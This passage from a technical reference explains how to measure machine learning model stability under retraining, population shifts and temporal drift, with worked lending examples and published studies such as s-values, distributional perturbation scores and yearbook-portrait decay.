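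The choice of technique adds further variation. Yusufujiang, Andaur Navarro and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction models developed using artificial intelligence*, trained five kinds of model on 6,087 patients with a suspected blood clot in the leg. A random forest estimated one patient's risk at 0.03, while a neural network estimated it at 0.37. The forest's poor calibration explains some of the difference, and both estimates were above the treatment threshold of 0.02. Three models that all had an AUC of 0.84 estimated a second patient's risk at 0.011, 0.012 and 0.028. This gap is much smaller, but the estimates fall on both sides of the threshold, so the choice of model could change the diagnosis.

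### What a routine retraining would change

One practical use of these tests is to estimate how many applicants will get a different answer for no good reason if a lender retrains its model on similar data next quarter.

Prastalo and Jablonka (2026), in *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning*, trained pairs of neural networks on separate bootstrap samples of each of nine chemistry datasets. The two networks' accuracy differed by 1.3 to 4.2 percentage points on average, but they disagreed on 8.0% to 21.8% of the test cases. On one dataset, accuracy differed by 1.8 points while 16.1% of the predictions changed. About 9% of the cases must therefore have gone from wrong to right and about 7% from right to wrong, changes that mostly cancel out in the accuracy figures.

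A real retraining usually reuses many of the old records, so it should change less than this. For a model that behaves roughly like an average of its training records, the expected movement follows from the overlap. Suppose a lender trains on 24 months of loans, with an average MAPE of 0.023 in the bootstrap test, and nothing about its borrowers changes:

| Retraining | Movement relative to the bootstrap test | Average change in prediction |
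|---|---|---|
| Add three new months, keep all the old ones | 0.33 | 0.008 |
| Add three new months, drop the oldest three | 0.50 | 0.012 |
| Replace all 24 months | 1.41 | 0.033 |

The last figure is above 1 because the old and new samples each add their own random variation, whereas the bootstrap test holds the original model fixed. These figures will not closely match results for deep trees, and a neural network's random seed can add variation no matter how much the data overlap.

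The lender can also use such figures as a baseline. If it retrains the model without the oldest three months of data and the predictions for the same applicants move by 0.03 on average instead of 0.012, the difference is probably not due to chance in sampling, and the lender should check whether the relation between inputs and defaults has changed.

Retraining can also identify in advance many of the applicants whose predictions will flip. Watson-Daniels and colleagues found that the cases on which equally good models disagree often include most of those that flip when new data arrive. Prastalo and Jablonka retrained once more and ranked cases by how much their predictions changed. The top 30% contained between 58% and 100% of the flips, depending on the dataset.

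To reduce the flips, the lender can average several models trained on different bootstrap samples, which is called bagging. Bagging cut disagreement by 40% to 54% on all nine datasets without loss of accuracy, but it multiplies the computation needed for training. Averaging networks trained on the same sample with different seeds had no consistent effect, because every network in the average shares that sample's peculiarities. *Bootstrapping-based Regularisation for Reducing Individual Prediction Instability in Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (2026) instead trains a single model to be stable across bootstrap samples, which doctors can interpret more easily than an average of many models.

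### Keeping successive models similar

Bertsimas, Digalakis and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Stable Machine Learning Model Retraining via Slowly Varying Sequences*, train a sequence of models, one for the data available at each date. They look for the sequence with the smallest total distance between successive models, while keeping each model's error within a set percentage of the best achievable at its date. On average, giving up 2% of predictive power made the sequence 30% more stable. They tested the method on regressions, trees and neural networks, and a large US hospital uses it to predict mortality.

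The 30% mainly concerns the models' structure. For a linear model, the distance is the sum of squared changes in the coefficients, and for other models it can be a change in the tree or in the importance of each input. The method also allows distances based on predictions, but it mainly aims to keep the explanation of the model consistent for users.

A model's structure and its predictions can change separately. Suppose two credit bureaus supply nearly identical scores, and retraining changes their coefficients from 0.5 and 0.5 to 1 and 0. The distance between the two models is 0.5, but hardly any applicant's prediction changes. Singh and Castillo's 78 models had very different coefficients but mostly made the same predictions. Conversely, a small change in the intercept could flip the predictions for everyone just above a cutoff. A lender that wants to protect applicants from arbitrary changes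 should measure changes in predictions directly.

Bertsimas and colleagues expect the limit on error to make the models follow the data when conditions change. But each model is trained on all the earlier batches as well as the newest. After eight quarters of equal size, the newest is an eighth of the data, so a model could fit it rather badly and still meet the limit.

### Every resample comes from the same period

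Bootstrap samples contain only records that the lender already has. Rothenhäusler and Bühlmann call what bootstrapping measures "internal sampling stability" and distinguish it from validity in a population different from the one in the data. Riley and Collins warn that bootstrapping measures instability only in the population the training sample came from.

With the full GUSTO-I dataset, a narrow range of predictions could be misleading. Suppose better treatment has halved every patient's risk since the trial. A patient with a predicted risk of 0.20 now has a true risk of 0.10, but the refitted models still predict 0.15 to 0.25. Their predictions are close together because the models were all fitted to the same outdated death rates. Resampling whole months instead of individual records would capture variation between months during the trial, but not a change that came after it.

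Resampling can even favor the model that will predict worse in the future. If a lender trains on ten years of loans instead of two, it has about five times as many records, and the bootstrap ranges should shrink by a factor of about 2.2. If borrowers' behavior has changed over those ten years, the older loans pull the predictions toward a relation that no longer holds, but the ten-year model would still get the better stability score.

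## Measuring how large a population shift the model tolerates

A tester can also start from the highest error the lender could accept and look for the smallest change in population that would cause it. The larger that change, the more stable the model. Namkoong, Ma and Glynn (2022), in *Minimax Optimal Estimation of Stability Under Distribution Shift*, prefer this approach because people find it easier to name a tolerable error than a plausible size of shift. The lender must still judge whether a shift of that size is likely.

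### The smallest harmful reweighting

The simplest change to consider is a reweighting of the test set. If record *i* has a share *pᵢ* of the original test set and *qᵢ* of the reweighted one, the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two is

$$D=\sum_i q_i\ln\frac{q_i}{p_i}$$

It is zero when the shares are unchanged and grows as they move apart.

Suppose a classifier is wrong on 100 of 1,000 test cases and the lender's limit is an error rate of 15%. The smallest reweighting that reaches the limit gives all the wrong cases one weight and all the correct cases another, because variation within either group would add to the divergence without raising the error. Each wrong case must count 1.5 times and each correct case 0.944 times. For a current error rate *e* and a limit *c*, the divergence is

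$$D=c\ln\frac{c}{e}+(1-c)\ln\frac{1-c}{1-e}$$

which here gives 0.15 × ln(1.5) + 0.85 × ln(0.944) ≈ 0.012.

In *The s-value*, Gupta and Rothenhäusler (2021) convert the divergence *D* into a number between 0 and 1, *s* = e^(−*D*). They designed it to measure the smallest shift that could reverse the sign of a statistic, such as the estimated effect of a job program. To apply it to an error rate, the tester subtracts the limit from each loss, so that the average changes sign when the error passes the limit. A high s-value is a bad sign, because a small shift is then enough to push the error past the limit.

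| Error rate after the shift | Weight of each wrong case | Weight of each correct case | Divergence | s-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 1.5 | 0.94 | 0.012 | 0.99 |
| 20% | 2 | 0.89 | 0.044 | 0.96 |
| 30% | 3 | 0.78 | 0.154 | 0.86 |
| 50% | 5 | 0.56 | 0.511 | 0.60 |

The same idea works for any loss ℓ, including squared error. Gupta and Rothenhäusler use a classical result by Donsker and Varadhan, which reduces the search over all possible populations to a search for one number λ:

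$$s=\min_{\lambda}\ \mathbb{E}\big[e^{\lambda(\ell-c)}\big]$$

The smallest harmful shift multiplies each record's weight by a factor proportional to e^(λℓ), so the records with the worst predictions gain the most weight. In the 30% row, the minimum is at λ = 1.35, so the factor for a wrong case is e^1.35 ≈ 3.86 times the factor for a correct one (3 versus 0.78). If the losses are unbounded, the estimate depends heavily on the few largest losses in the test set. Namkoong and colleagues prove that every estimator becomes less precise when the limit is far above the current average loss.

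For error rates, the unrestricted s-value depends only on the current error rate and the limit, so it adds nothing to ordinary test error for ranking classifiers. Two classifiers that are both wrong on 10% of cases get the same s-value, even if one makes nearly all its mistakes on self-employed applicants and the other spreads them evenly.

This measure is more informative for losses that vary in size. Namkoong and colleagues compared ways of scheduling jobs in a simulated queue. A neural network had the lowest average cost, 1,869 compared with 1,904 for a simple rule. But raising the cost to about 3,721 took a larger shift for the simple rule (a divergence of 0.236) than for the network (0.225). The simple rule was also more robust under five simulated changes, such as a sudden rise in arrivals.

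### How large real shifts are

To judge whether a divergence is large, the tester can compare it with differences between real populations. Rothenhäusler and Bühlmann cite a benchmark by Devaux and Egami, who calculated e^(−*D*) for pairs of national surveys and found an average of 0.86. If a result's s-value is above 0.86, a population shift of ordinary size could overturn the result.

By this standard the classifier looks extremely fragile. Its s-value for a 15% limit is 0.99, and a shift about as large as the average difference between two national surveys could triple its error to 30%. However, 1,000 test cases are too few to settle the comparison at 30%, because the true error rate could be anywhere from about 8% to 12%, which gives s-values from 0.82 to 0.89. Gupta and Rothenhäusler suggest treating values above 0.6 as a warning, although they say the threshold should depend on the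 expected shift. For a classifier with 10% error, every limit below 50% gives an s-value above 0.6, so that threshold is of little use for error rates.

These results look alarming because the worst-case shift changes only the share of cases the model gets wrong. Real populations also differ in ways that have little to do with the model's mistakes. Suppose half the applicants are men, and the error rate is 11% for men and 9% for women. If the share of men rises to 77%, the divergence is 0.154, the same as for the shift that triples the error, but the error rises only from 10% to 10.5%. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026), a paper on detecting harmful shifts in the data given to neural networks for tables, also separates the size of a shift from its harm. Its experiments on income and hospital readmission data included benign shifts.

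The worst case is not always far-fetched, though. The three changes to the lender's population in the first section of this reference had these divergences:

| Change | Divergence | e^(−*D*) | Rise in average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift: high-debt share rises from 20% to 50% | 0.223 | 0.80 | 0.021 |
| Label shift: overall default rate doubles | 0.015 | 0.99 | 0.031 |
| Concept drift: high-debt default rate doubles | 0.009 | 0.99 | 0.016 |

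The concept drift's divergence is 1/25 of the covariate shift's, but it does three quarters as much damage. The label shift, which represents a recession, is almost the worst case for its divergence, since no reweighting with the same divergence could raise the squared error by even 1% more. Nearly all of this model's squared error comes from borrowers who default, so the most harmful reweighting mainly increases the share of defaulters, as a recession does.

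A benchmark therefore has to cover the same variables as the score. If the lender compares only the inputs of past and present applicants, the divergence for the concept drift in the table is zero. Adding variables can raise the divergence but never lower it, so a benchmark for age and income is too small for a shift in 40 inputs and the outcome. The appropriate threshold also depends on the kind of population. Rothenhäusler and Bühlmann report that a lower threshold is appropriate when generalizing from national surveys to people recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks.

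For a single variable, a lender may already be able to estimate the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the population stability index. The index is the sum of the divergences in the two directions, which are nearly equal for small shifts, so each is about half the index.

### Shifts in one variable

Restricting what may change makes the s-value less pessimistic and more informative. Gupta and Rothenhäusler let the distribution of a chosen variable *E* change while everything else keeps its present relation to *E*. The formula is the same as before, except that each record's loss gives way to the average loss among records with the same value of *E*:

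$$s_E=\min_{\lambda}\ \mathbb{E}\big[e^{\lambda(\mathbb{E}[\ell\mid E]-c)}\big]$$

Suppose the classifier's error rate is 5% for low-debt applicants and 30% for high-debt applicants, who make up 20% of the total. Its overall error is 10%. If only the mix of low and high debt can change, the error reaches 15% when 40% of applicants have high debt. The divergence for this shift is 0.105, more than eight times the 0.012 for an unrestricted shift, and the s-value is 0.90 instead of 0.99. The error reaches 30% only if every applicant has high debt, which gives an s-value of 0.20. No mix can raise the error above 30%, so the s-value for any higher limit is 0.

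This version can distinguish classifiers with the same overall error. If another classifier had error rates of 9% and 14%, no change in the debt mix could raise its error to 15%. The lender can also calculate an s-value for each input and monitor the inputs with the highest values most closely.

With many variables, the tester has to estimate the average loss for each combination of their values. Namkoong and colleagues do this with a second model, which predicts the first model's error. They tested a classifier of health survey respondents, which had an error rate of 14.9%, and allowed only ten core variables, such as employment and years of education, to shift. The error rate reached 44.1% at a divergence of 0.64, whereas the formula for an unrestricted shift gives 0.24. Part of this gap may come from the second model. If it fails to identify the groups with high error, its predictions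 stay too close to the average and the classifier looks more stable than it is.

Rothenhäusler and Bühlmann give an example with data on savings in different countries. In a linear regression, countries with a larger share of people under 15 save less. The s-value for shifts in that share is 0.368, which corresponds to a divergence of 1.00. Rothenhäusler and Bühlmann compare this with benchmarks for how far the variable has moved:

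| | e^(−*D*) | Divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Shift that could reverse the coefficient's sign | 0.368 | 1.00 |
| Benchmark for the United States | 0.17 | 1.77 |
| Benchmark for Mexico | 0.54 | 0.62 |

The shift for the United States is large enough to reverse the sign, so they advise concern about new data from there but not from Mexico. But the comparison uses only the size of each shift, and the United States could have shifted in a harmless direction. When the new distribution of a variable is known, the tester can test this more directly by reweighting the old records to match it and recalculating the result.

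Covariate shift can raise a model's error rate even if the model is exactly right, but it can't change the coefficients of a linear model that describes the relation correctly. The s-value of those coefficients for such shifts is therefore 0. Gupta and Rothenhäusler demonstrate this with Anscombe's quartet, four small datasets that give the same regression line and the same *p*-value. In the first, the points scatter around a straight line and the s-value is 0. In the second, they follow a curve, so the slope depends on which part of the curve the data cover, and the s-value is 0.63.

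### Letting records move as well as change weight

Reweighting can't produce an applicant unlike anyone in the test set or imitate a fault that corrupts individual records. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) points out that the same observed shift can come from a changed population or from a fault in the data pipeline. For instance, a lender might notice that more applications list an income of zero. If more applicants really have no income, the tester should give those records more weight. If a payroll feed has failed and the software records missing incomes as zero, the tester should overwrite some incomes with zero and keep the true outcomes. In experiments with simulated faults, separating the two causes generally improved estimates of both the model's current performance and the benefit of repairing the data.

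Blanchet, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Stability Evaluation through Distributional Perturbation Analysis*, combine both kinds of change in one score. Each test record starts with inputs *x̂* and a weight of 1. The tester may move the inputs to *x* and change the weight to *w*, at a cost of

$$\theta_1\,w\,\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2+\theta_2\,(w\ln w-w+1)$$

The first term penalizes the squared distance that the record moves, and the second penalizes the change in its weight. Changing the outcome has an infinite cost. The stability score *R* is the smallest average cost of changes that raise the weighted average loss to the limit *c* while keeping the average weight at 1. A higher score means a more stable model. This score gives the smallest cost for a chosen rise in loss, whereas the Lipschitz-Wasserstein bound limits the rise in loss for a given distance.

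The parameter θ₁ sets the penalty for changing a record's inputs, and θ₂ sets the penalty for changing its weight. If θ₁ is infinite, the inputs are fixed, and the score is θ₂ times the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the smallest harmful reweighting. If θ₂ is infinite, the weights are fixed and only the inputs can change. Blanchet and colleagues keep 1/θ₁ + 1/θ₂ constant (at 5 in their experiments), so lowering one penalty raises the other.

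The score looks hard to calculate because it involves every possible population, but an equivalent dual problem has just one unknown number in its outer search:

$$R=\max_{h\ge 0}\Big\{hc-\theta_2\ln\mathbb{E}\big[e^{m_h/\theta_2}\big]\Big\},\qquad m_h=\max_x\big\{h\,\ell(x,y)-\theta_1\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2\big\}$$

Here *h* is the multiplier on each unit of extra loss. For a given *h*, the inner problem is to find the move for each record that maximizes *h* times the extra loss, minus a penalty for distance. The exponential then gives more weight to records for which this maximum is larger. At the best *h*, the weighted loss just reaches the limit. For neural networks, the tester can only approximate the inner problem, usually by moving the inputs in small steps that increase the loss. If this search misses a harmful move, the score overstates the model's stability.

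When the loss is 1 for a wrong decision and 0 for a correct one, *m_h* is *h* − θ₁*d*², or zero if that is negative, where *d* is the distance to the nearest inputs at which the model would get the record wrong. Take a classifier with 10% error and a limit of 30%. Another 20% of records are correct but close to a mistake, with *d*² = 0.1, and the rest are far away. With θ₁ = 1 and θ₂ = 0.25, there are three ways to reach the limit:

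| Change | Average cost |
|---|---|
| Only change weights | 0.038 |
| Only move records | 0.020 |
| Best combination | 0.018 |

The best combination gives the misclassified records 42% more weight and moves about a sixth of all records far enough to be misclassified too. If the nearest correctly classified records were one unit from being misclassified, reweighting alone would be best and the score would be 0.038. The score can therefore distinguish two classifiers with the same error rate, which the unrestricted s-value can't do.

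The score has no natural units, so a score of 0.018 doesn't correspond to any number of months. It also changes with the perturbation penalties and the scale of the inputs, so it is suitable only for comparing models under identical settings.

### The income experiment

Blanchet and colleagues tested the score on census data from California, where the task was to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. They trained small neural networks on data from 2,000 people and evaluated them on data from another 2,000. They compared ordinary training with adversarial training, which alters the inputs during training to make them harder to classify, and tilted training, which gives more weight to people for whom the model's loss is high.

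Adversarial training and tilted training both gave clearly higher stability scores than ordinary training. Adversarial training did better when the penalty for moving records was low, and tilted training did better when the penalty for changing the records' weights was low. Each network was most stable under the kind of change that its training resembled. This suggests that the score measures what it should, but also that a tester can change which method scores higher by changing the penalties.

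The experiment used an extreme limit on the loss, a cross-entropy of 3.0. Cross-entropy is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the correct answer. A model that assigns every answer a probability of 50% has a loss of only 0.69, and a loss of 3.0 corresponds to assigning the correct answer a probability of about 5% every time. The scores therefore compare how hard it is to make the networks fail completely, and the ranking could differ for the modest deterioration that usually concerns a lender.

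Blanchet and colleagues also scored the stability of single features, by not letting the values of any other feature change. They set the error limit at 40%, with θ₁ = 1 and θ₂ = 0.25. The neural network was 82% accurate and a logistic regression 83%, and both were notably sensitive to the feature that recorded whether a person was American Indian. The network was only 72% accurate for the racial group with the worst results. Adversarial training that altered only the American Indian feature improved the worst group's accuracy more than training that altered all the racial features.

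This version still lets record weights change, which caps the feature scores. For a model with 18% error, reweighting alone raises the error to the 40% limit with a measured shift of about 0.033, so no feature can score higher than that. Features the model doesn't use all get this maximum score.

The results don't support a general preference for simple models. The logistic regression was less sensitive to its inputs than the network in the income task and in predicting deaths among Brazilian COVID-19 patients. But in a third task, predicting who has public health insurance, the network was less sensitive and more accurate (71% against 67%).

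In the COVID-19 task, both models were very sensitive to age. The logistic regression tended to predict survival for young patients and death for old ones, whatever their symptoms. Its accuracy in these groups was high, but it scored poorly on a measure that weights deaths and survivals equally. Using a separate model for each age group substantially improved that score for the youngest and oldest patients. Stability analysis can identify a variable that a model relies on too heavily, even when the model's accuracy is high.

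### Treating shifts as random

A lender may care more about a typical shift than the worst one if nobody is choosing the most harmful change. *Calibrated inference* (Jeong and Rothenhäusler, 2022) models the difference between the sampled population and the target population, which for a lender is the future population, as the sum of many small, random changes. These make each kind of record slightly more or less common than it is in the target population.

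The effects of random population changes on the error rate largely cancel out. Suppose there are 1,000 equally common kinds of applicant, and the model is wrong about 100 of them. If their frequencies change at random with a divergence of about 0.15, the error rate typically moves by about half a percentage point. A shift of the same size toward the 100 kinds the model gets wrong raises the error rate by 20 points.

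Under this model, the average of any quantity ℓ over *n* test cases is still right on average, but its variance is larger than usual by a factor δ²:

$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar\ell)\approx\frac{\delta^2}{n}\operatorname{Var}(\ell)$$

If there is no shift, δ = 1. With a 10% error rate on 1,000 cases, the standard error is √(0.1 × 0.9 / 1,000) ≈ 0.0095, and the usual 95% margin is 1.96 times that, or 1.9 percentage points. If δ is 5, the margin is 9.3 points, so the error rate in the target population could plausibly be from about 1% to 19%.

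Adding test cases barely narrows the margin. The factor δ follows δ² ≈ 1 + *n*τ², where *n* is the number of test cases and τ² is the variance that comes from the shift itself. With *n* = 1,000 and δ = 5, τ² is 0.024. With 100,000 cases from the same shifted population, δ rises to 49 and the margin is still 9.1 points. Because δ grows with *n*, δ values from datasets of different sizes aren't comparable, but τ² values are.

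Unlike covariate shift, this model lets the relation between inputs and outcome change as well. *Out-of-distribution generalization under random, dense distributional shifts* (Jeong and Rothenhäusler, 2024) shows that the average outcome in a group moves more if the group is small and its outcomes vary a lot. With the τ² above, the default rate would typically move by about 2 percentage points among low-debt borrowers and about 10 among high-debt ones. The high-debt rate is only 10% to begin with, so δ = 5 on 1,000 cases describes a very large shift.

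### Estimating delta

One way to estimate δ is to use known facts about the target population. The lender may not know next month's defaults, but it can soon calculate the new applicants' average age and income. For each average, it computes the usual *t* statistic, the difference between the old sample's average and the new one, divided by the old sample's standard error. The new group must be large enough for its own sampling error to be negligible. The average of the squared *t* statistics estimates δ².

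If four uncorrelated inputs have *t* statistics of 1, −5, 5 and 7, their squares average 25, so the estimate of δ is 5. Four inputs give only a rough estimate, which we can allow for by replacing 1.96 with 2.78, the corresponding value from a *t* distribution with four degrees of freedom. This widens the margin from 9.3 to 13.2 points.

The other way to estimate δ is to compare several estimates of the same quantity. Suppose a lender has ten branches with 100 test cases each and believes that the model's true error rate is the same at all of them. Sampling alone would give the branches' error rates a standard deviation of 3 points. If the actual standard deviation is 6 points, twice that, the estimate of δ is 2. If the true error rates differ between branches, the method counts those differences as random shift and generally makes the margin too wide. The estimates also can't come from nearly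 the same records, because they would then agree closely however large the shift was.

Rothenhäusler and Bühlmann tested the first approach on a voting experiment in Michigan. They reassigned the treatment at random, so that it had no effect, and hid which voters lived in the same household. A correct test should then give a *p*-value below 0.05 about 5% of the time. The ordinary test did so 11% of the time, and the version with an estimated δ did so 6.5% of the time. This is good evidence that the method can detect hidden links between records, but these differ from change over time.

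### Drift with a steady direction

Using inputs to estimate δ for the error rate relies on the symmetry assumption that any two events with the same probability are equally exposed to random change. A single δ then applies to every average, including those the lender can't yet observe. Jeong and Rothenhäusler suggest checking whether the standardized differences between two datasets follow a normal distribution. They did so for 1,000 pairs of genes in data from different human tissues. They also cite a study of refugee placement in which the random model successfully described shifts over time.

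Lending data can easily violate this assumption. Inflation raises nearly all incomes but doesn't change many other inputs. If income has a *t* statistic of 20 and three other inputs have *t* statistics near 1, the estimate of δ is about 10 and the margin for the error rate is 19 points, even if the model remains accurate at higher incomes. If default rates double while the inputs stay the same, the estimate is about 1 and the margin stays at 1.9 points, although the error may have risen by far more.

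Shifts also add up faster when they keep the same direction. If each quarter changes the error rate by 1 point in a random direction, the typical change after eight quarters is √8 ≈ 2.8 points. If every change is in the same direction, the total is 8 points. A lender that estimates δ from one quarter and assumes independent shifts would greatly underestimate two years of steady drift. To check for steady drift, the lender can calculate each input's *t* statistic separately for successive quarters. If an input keeps moving in the same direction, the lender should extend that trend to the end of the planned period and test the model on the result.

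## Measuring decay on dated data

A lender with several years of old loans can measure temporal decay directly with out-of-time tests. For each of many past dates, it trains a model only on earlier loans and tests it on later ones. The results show how quickly such models have decayed so far, which is what a perturbation score would have to predict.

### The drift matrix

Holzinger and Colletti (2026), in *Drift Happens*, arrange such results in a temporal drift matrix. They divide the data into periods and, for each period *i*, train a model on everything up to the end of that period. The entry *Mᵢⱼ* is this model's performance on data from period *j*. For periods that a model has trained on, they test it only on a held-out 30% of the records. An invented lender with three years of loans might get these AUCs:

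| Model trained on loans up to | Tested on 2021 | Tested on 2022 | Tested on 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| 2022 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.72 |
| 2023 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.74 |

Three numbers summarize the matrix:

$$\text{in-period}=\operatorname{mean}_i M_{ii}\qquad \text{future}=\operatorname{mean}_{j>i}M_{ij}\qquad \text{decay}=\text{in-period}-\text{future}$$

The in-period score is the average of the diagonal, (0.80 + 0.81 + 0.74) / 3 = 0.783. The future score is the average of the three cells where the test year comes after the training data, (0.78 + 0.70 + 0.72) / 3 = 0.733. The decay is the in-period score minus the future score, 0.05. For an error measure, where lower is better, the decay is the future score minus the in-period score.

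These averages don't show how far ahead the models have to predict. With *K* equal periods, the average gap between the end of training and the test period is (*K* + 1)/3 periods. That is 16 months for the lender, but 35 years for a dataset with 104 yearly periods, which is longer than anyone would keep a default model. Holzinger and Colletti therefore also plot a forgetting curve, which gives the average performance at each gap. For the lender, average performance falls from 0.783 with no gap to 0.75 at one year and 0.70 at two years.

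### An aging model or a harder year

The lender's 2021 model falls from 0.80 in 2021 to 0.70 in 2023. But a model trained on loans up to 2023 reaches only 0.74 in that year, so the year was hard to predict even for a fresh model. The fall splits into two parts:

$$M_{ii}-M_{ij}=\underbrace{(M_{ii}-M_{jj})}_{\text{harder period}}+\underbrace{(M_{jj}-M_{ij})}_{\text{aging}}$$

Retraining would have avoided only 0.04 of the 0.10 fall, the part due to aging, and the other 0.06 would have remained. Only the aging part is measured by comparing two models on the same borrowers, so a year that is harder for every model doesn't affect it.

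Luu, Khashabi and colleagues (2021), in *Time Waits for No One! Analysis and Challenges of Temporal Misalignment*, trained the language model GPT-2 to identify a US politician's party from a tweet. They measured performance by F1, a score out of 100 that combines how many cases a classifier finds with how often it is right. A model trained on tweets from 2015 scored 91.4 on that year's tweets and 48.4 on tweets from 2020. A model trained on 2020 tweets scored 78.0 on the same 2020 test. About 13 points of the 43-point fall therefore reflect a harder year, and 30 reflect aging. One likely cause is label shift, since Republican tweets outnumbered Democratic ones by more than two to one in 2015 and the reverse was true by 2020.

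In *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (2026), aging seems to explain the smaller part of a fraud detection model's decline. The fixed model's F1 score fell from 0.27 to 0.20 over four periods, but retrained models also declined and stayed only 6% to 10% ahead. Even with a 10% lead in the last period, a retrained model would score 0.22, so aging explains roughly 0.02 of the 0.07 fall.

Luu and colleagues summarized aging in a temporal degradation score. For each test period, they measured how much worse models trained on data from other periods performed than the model trained on data from that period, and fitted a straight line to these losses. The slope is the performance lost for each period between the training and test data. In the lender's 2023 column, the losses are 0.04, 0.02 and 0, so the slope is 0.02 a year. Across eight language tasks, the average slope ranged from 0.26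 points a year for predicting the star ratings of Yelp reviews to 7.72 for the political tweets. The score also counts models trained on data from after the test period, although a model in use can only be trained on earlier data. Fitting a straight line can also hide a sudden failure.

A newer measure uses only older models. Xiong, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer*, define the aging effect at a gap of Δ years as

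$$A(\Delta)=\frac{1}{T-\Delta}\sum_{t=\Delta+1}^{T}\frac{\text{AUC}_t-\text{AUC}_{t-\Delta}}{\text{AUC}_t-0.5}$$

Both AUCs are measured on test year *t*. AUC*ₜ* is for a model trained in that year, AUC*ₜ*₋Δ is for one trained Δ years earlier, and *T* is the number of years. The denominator subtracts 0.5 because random ranking already has an AUC of 0.5. For the lender, the one-year losses are 0.03/0.31 and 0.02/0.24, which average 9%. The two-year loss is 0.04/0.24, or 17%.

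Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026), in *Tracking Adaptation Time*, instead divide the old model's accuracy by the fresh model's. They define a stability horizon as the longest gap at which this ratio is still above a chosen limit. On satellite images, a model that they updated every year and then left alone had an average horizon of 5.1 years, but the limit was only 60% of the fresh model's accuracy, and the test ended after six years. The definition also ignores failures at shorter gaps, so a lender should stop counting at the first failure.

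For a fair comparison, the fresh model must also be trained on about as much data as the old one. The lender's 2023 model was trained on three years of loans and its 2021 model on one, so part of the 0.04 gap may come from having more data rather than newer data. Luu and colleagues avoided this by training each model on a single period, with about the same amount of data for each. A lender can do something similar by always training on the latest 24 months of loans, for example.

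### An early survey of model aging

In *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022) looked for aging in models trained on 32 datasets about weather, hospital delays, flight delays and share prices. They fitted four kinds of model to each dataset: a linear regression, a random forest, boosted trees and a neural network. For each of the 128 combinations of dataset and model, they simulated 20,000 deployments, each time training the model on the year of data before a random date and testing it a random number of days later.

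Performance degraded in 91% of the combinations. Some models got worse gradually, while others were accurate for a long time and then failed abruptly. In a third group, the typical error stayed low but the spread of errors grew. On the same weather data, a neural network began to fail after a year while a linear regression stayed accurate.

Vela and colleagues chose datasets without abrupt changes and concluded that aging is distinct from drift in the data. This can't be literally true, because a fixed model's expected error can change only if the joint distribution of inputs and outcomes changes. A better reading is that drift too subtle to notice in a plot of the outcome can ruin one model's predictions without affecting another's.

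The 91% may also overstate aging. The study divided each model's later squared error by its error at the time of training, but didn't compare the old model with a newly trained one. Random starting dates average out unusually hard years, but they don't remove a trend. If a share price doubles, forecasts that are just as accurate in percentage terms have four times the squared error. Share prices made up 11 of the 32 datasets.

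### A century of portraits

Holzinger and Colletti's longest dataset contains 37,921 yearbook portraits of American high school seniors from 1905 to 2013. The task is to classify each student as male or female. Holzinger and Colletti trained 12 models from scratch, including convolutional networks, which look for small local patterns anywhere in an image, and simple networks that treat the image as a list of pixel values. They also tested nine encoders, which are networks that other groups had trained on large image collections. They kept the encoders' weights fixed and trained only a final layer on the portraits.

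| Model | In-period accuracy | Future accuracy | Decay (points) | Share of advantage over guessing lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large convolutional network | 92.7% | 79.0% | 13.7 | 32% |
| Medium convolutional network | 92.3% | 78.4% | 13.9 | 33% |
| Medium simple network | 85.7% | 73.0% | 12.7 | 36% |
| Smallest simple network | 69.4% | 62.3% | 7.1 | 37% |
| Frozen encoder with the best future accuracy | 79.8% | 70.6% | 9.2 | 31% |
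| Frozen encoder with the least decay | 65.8% | 57.9% | 7.9 | 50% |

Each in-period figure here is the published future score plus the published decay. The paper's text once gives 62.3% as the smallest network's starting accuracy, but its results table lists this as the future score. The nine frozen encoders lost between 7.9 and 10.4 points.

Holzinger and Colletti conclude that the most accurate models degrade fastest, because the features that make a model accurate in one period are also the first to lose their meaning. The most accurate models did lose the most percentage points, but guessing gets about 50% right, so the smallest network had only 19 points to lose. The aging effect measures loss as a share of a model's advantage over guessing. By that measure, the convolutional networks lost about a third, the smallest network slightly more and the steadiest encoder half. The convolutional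 networks were also still the most accurate on future years. Choosing the model that lost the fewest percentage points would have meant getting 62% of later portraits right instead of 79%.

Portraits from some years were harder to classify than others, and accuracy varied almost as much for this reason as it did from decay. The large convolutional network had an in-period accuracy of 97.1% with training data ending in 1944, 85.9% with data ending in 1978 and 93.2% with data ending in 2012, although it had more data each time. After the 1978 cutoff, it classified 91.4% of later portraits correctly, so its decay was negative. The same was true of 18 of the 21 models. A fixed model doesn't learn as it ages, so the later portraits must have been easier. Iovine and colleagues found in the same collection that male and female portraits became harder to tell apart in the decades after the mid-1950s,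 which fits the low in-period accuracy at the 1978 cutoff.

The forgetting curves also need to be read with care. The convolutional networks start near 90% accuracy and fall fastest, and every model is close to 50% at the longest gaps. But the longest gaps involve only the earliest cutoffs, and most models trained on the 1905 portraits had learned almost nothing they could forget, since they were right about half the time or less even on portraits from that year.

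### Reviews and paper abstracts

Holzinger and Colletti also predicted star ratings from 300,000 Amazon reviews written between 2014 and 2023. Recurrent networks, which read the words in order, fitted the training period well, but their squared error rose the most on future reviews, by up to 0.128. It rose by 0.075 to 0.089 for simple networks that ignore word order. The best recurrent network was still more accurate on future reviews, with an average error of 0.797, compared with 0.834 for the best order-free network. The order-free networks did better when the training data ended in early 2014, but not at the three later cutoffs that the paper reports separately.

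The third task was to classify abstracts from the preprint server arXiv, dated 2000 to 2025, into seven subjects. The models trained for the task had in-period AUCs of about 97% to 98% and lost only 2.7 to 3.4 points. The frozen encoder DeBERTa-v3 decayed least of any model on the reviews but second most on the abstracts, where it lost 6.5 points. How well a model lasts therefore depends on the task as well as the kind of model.

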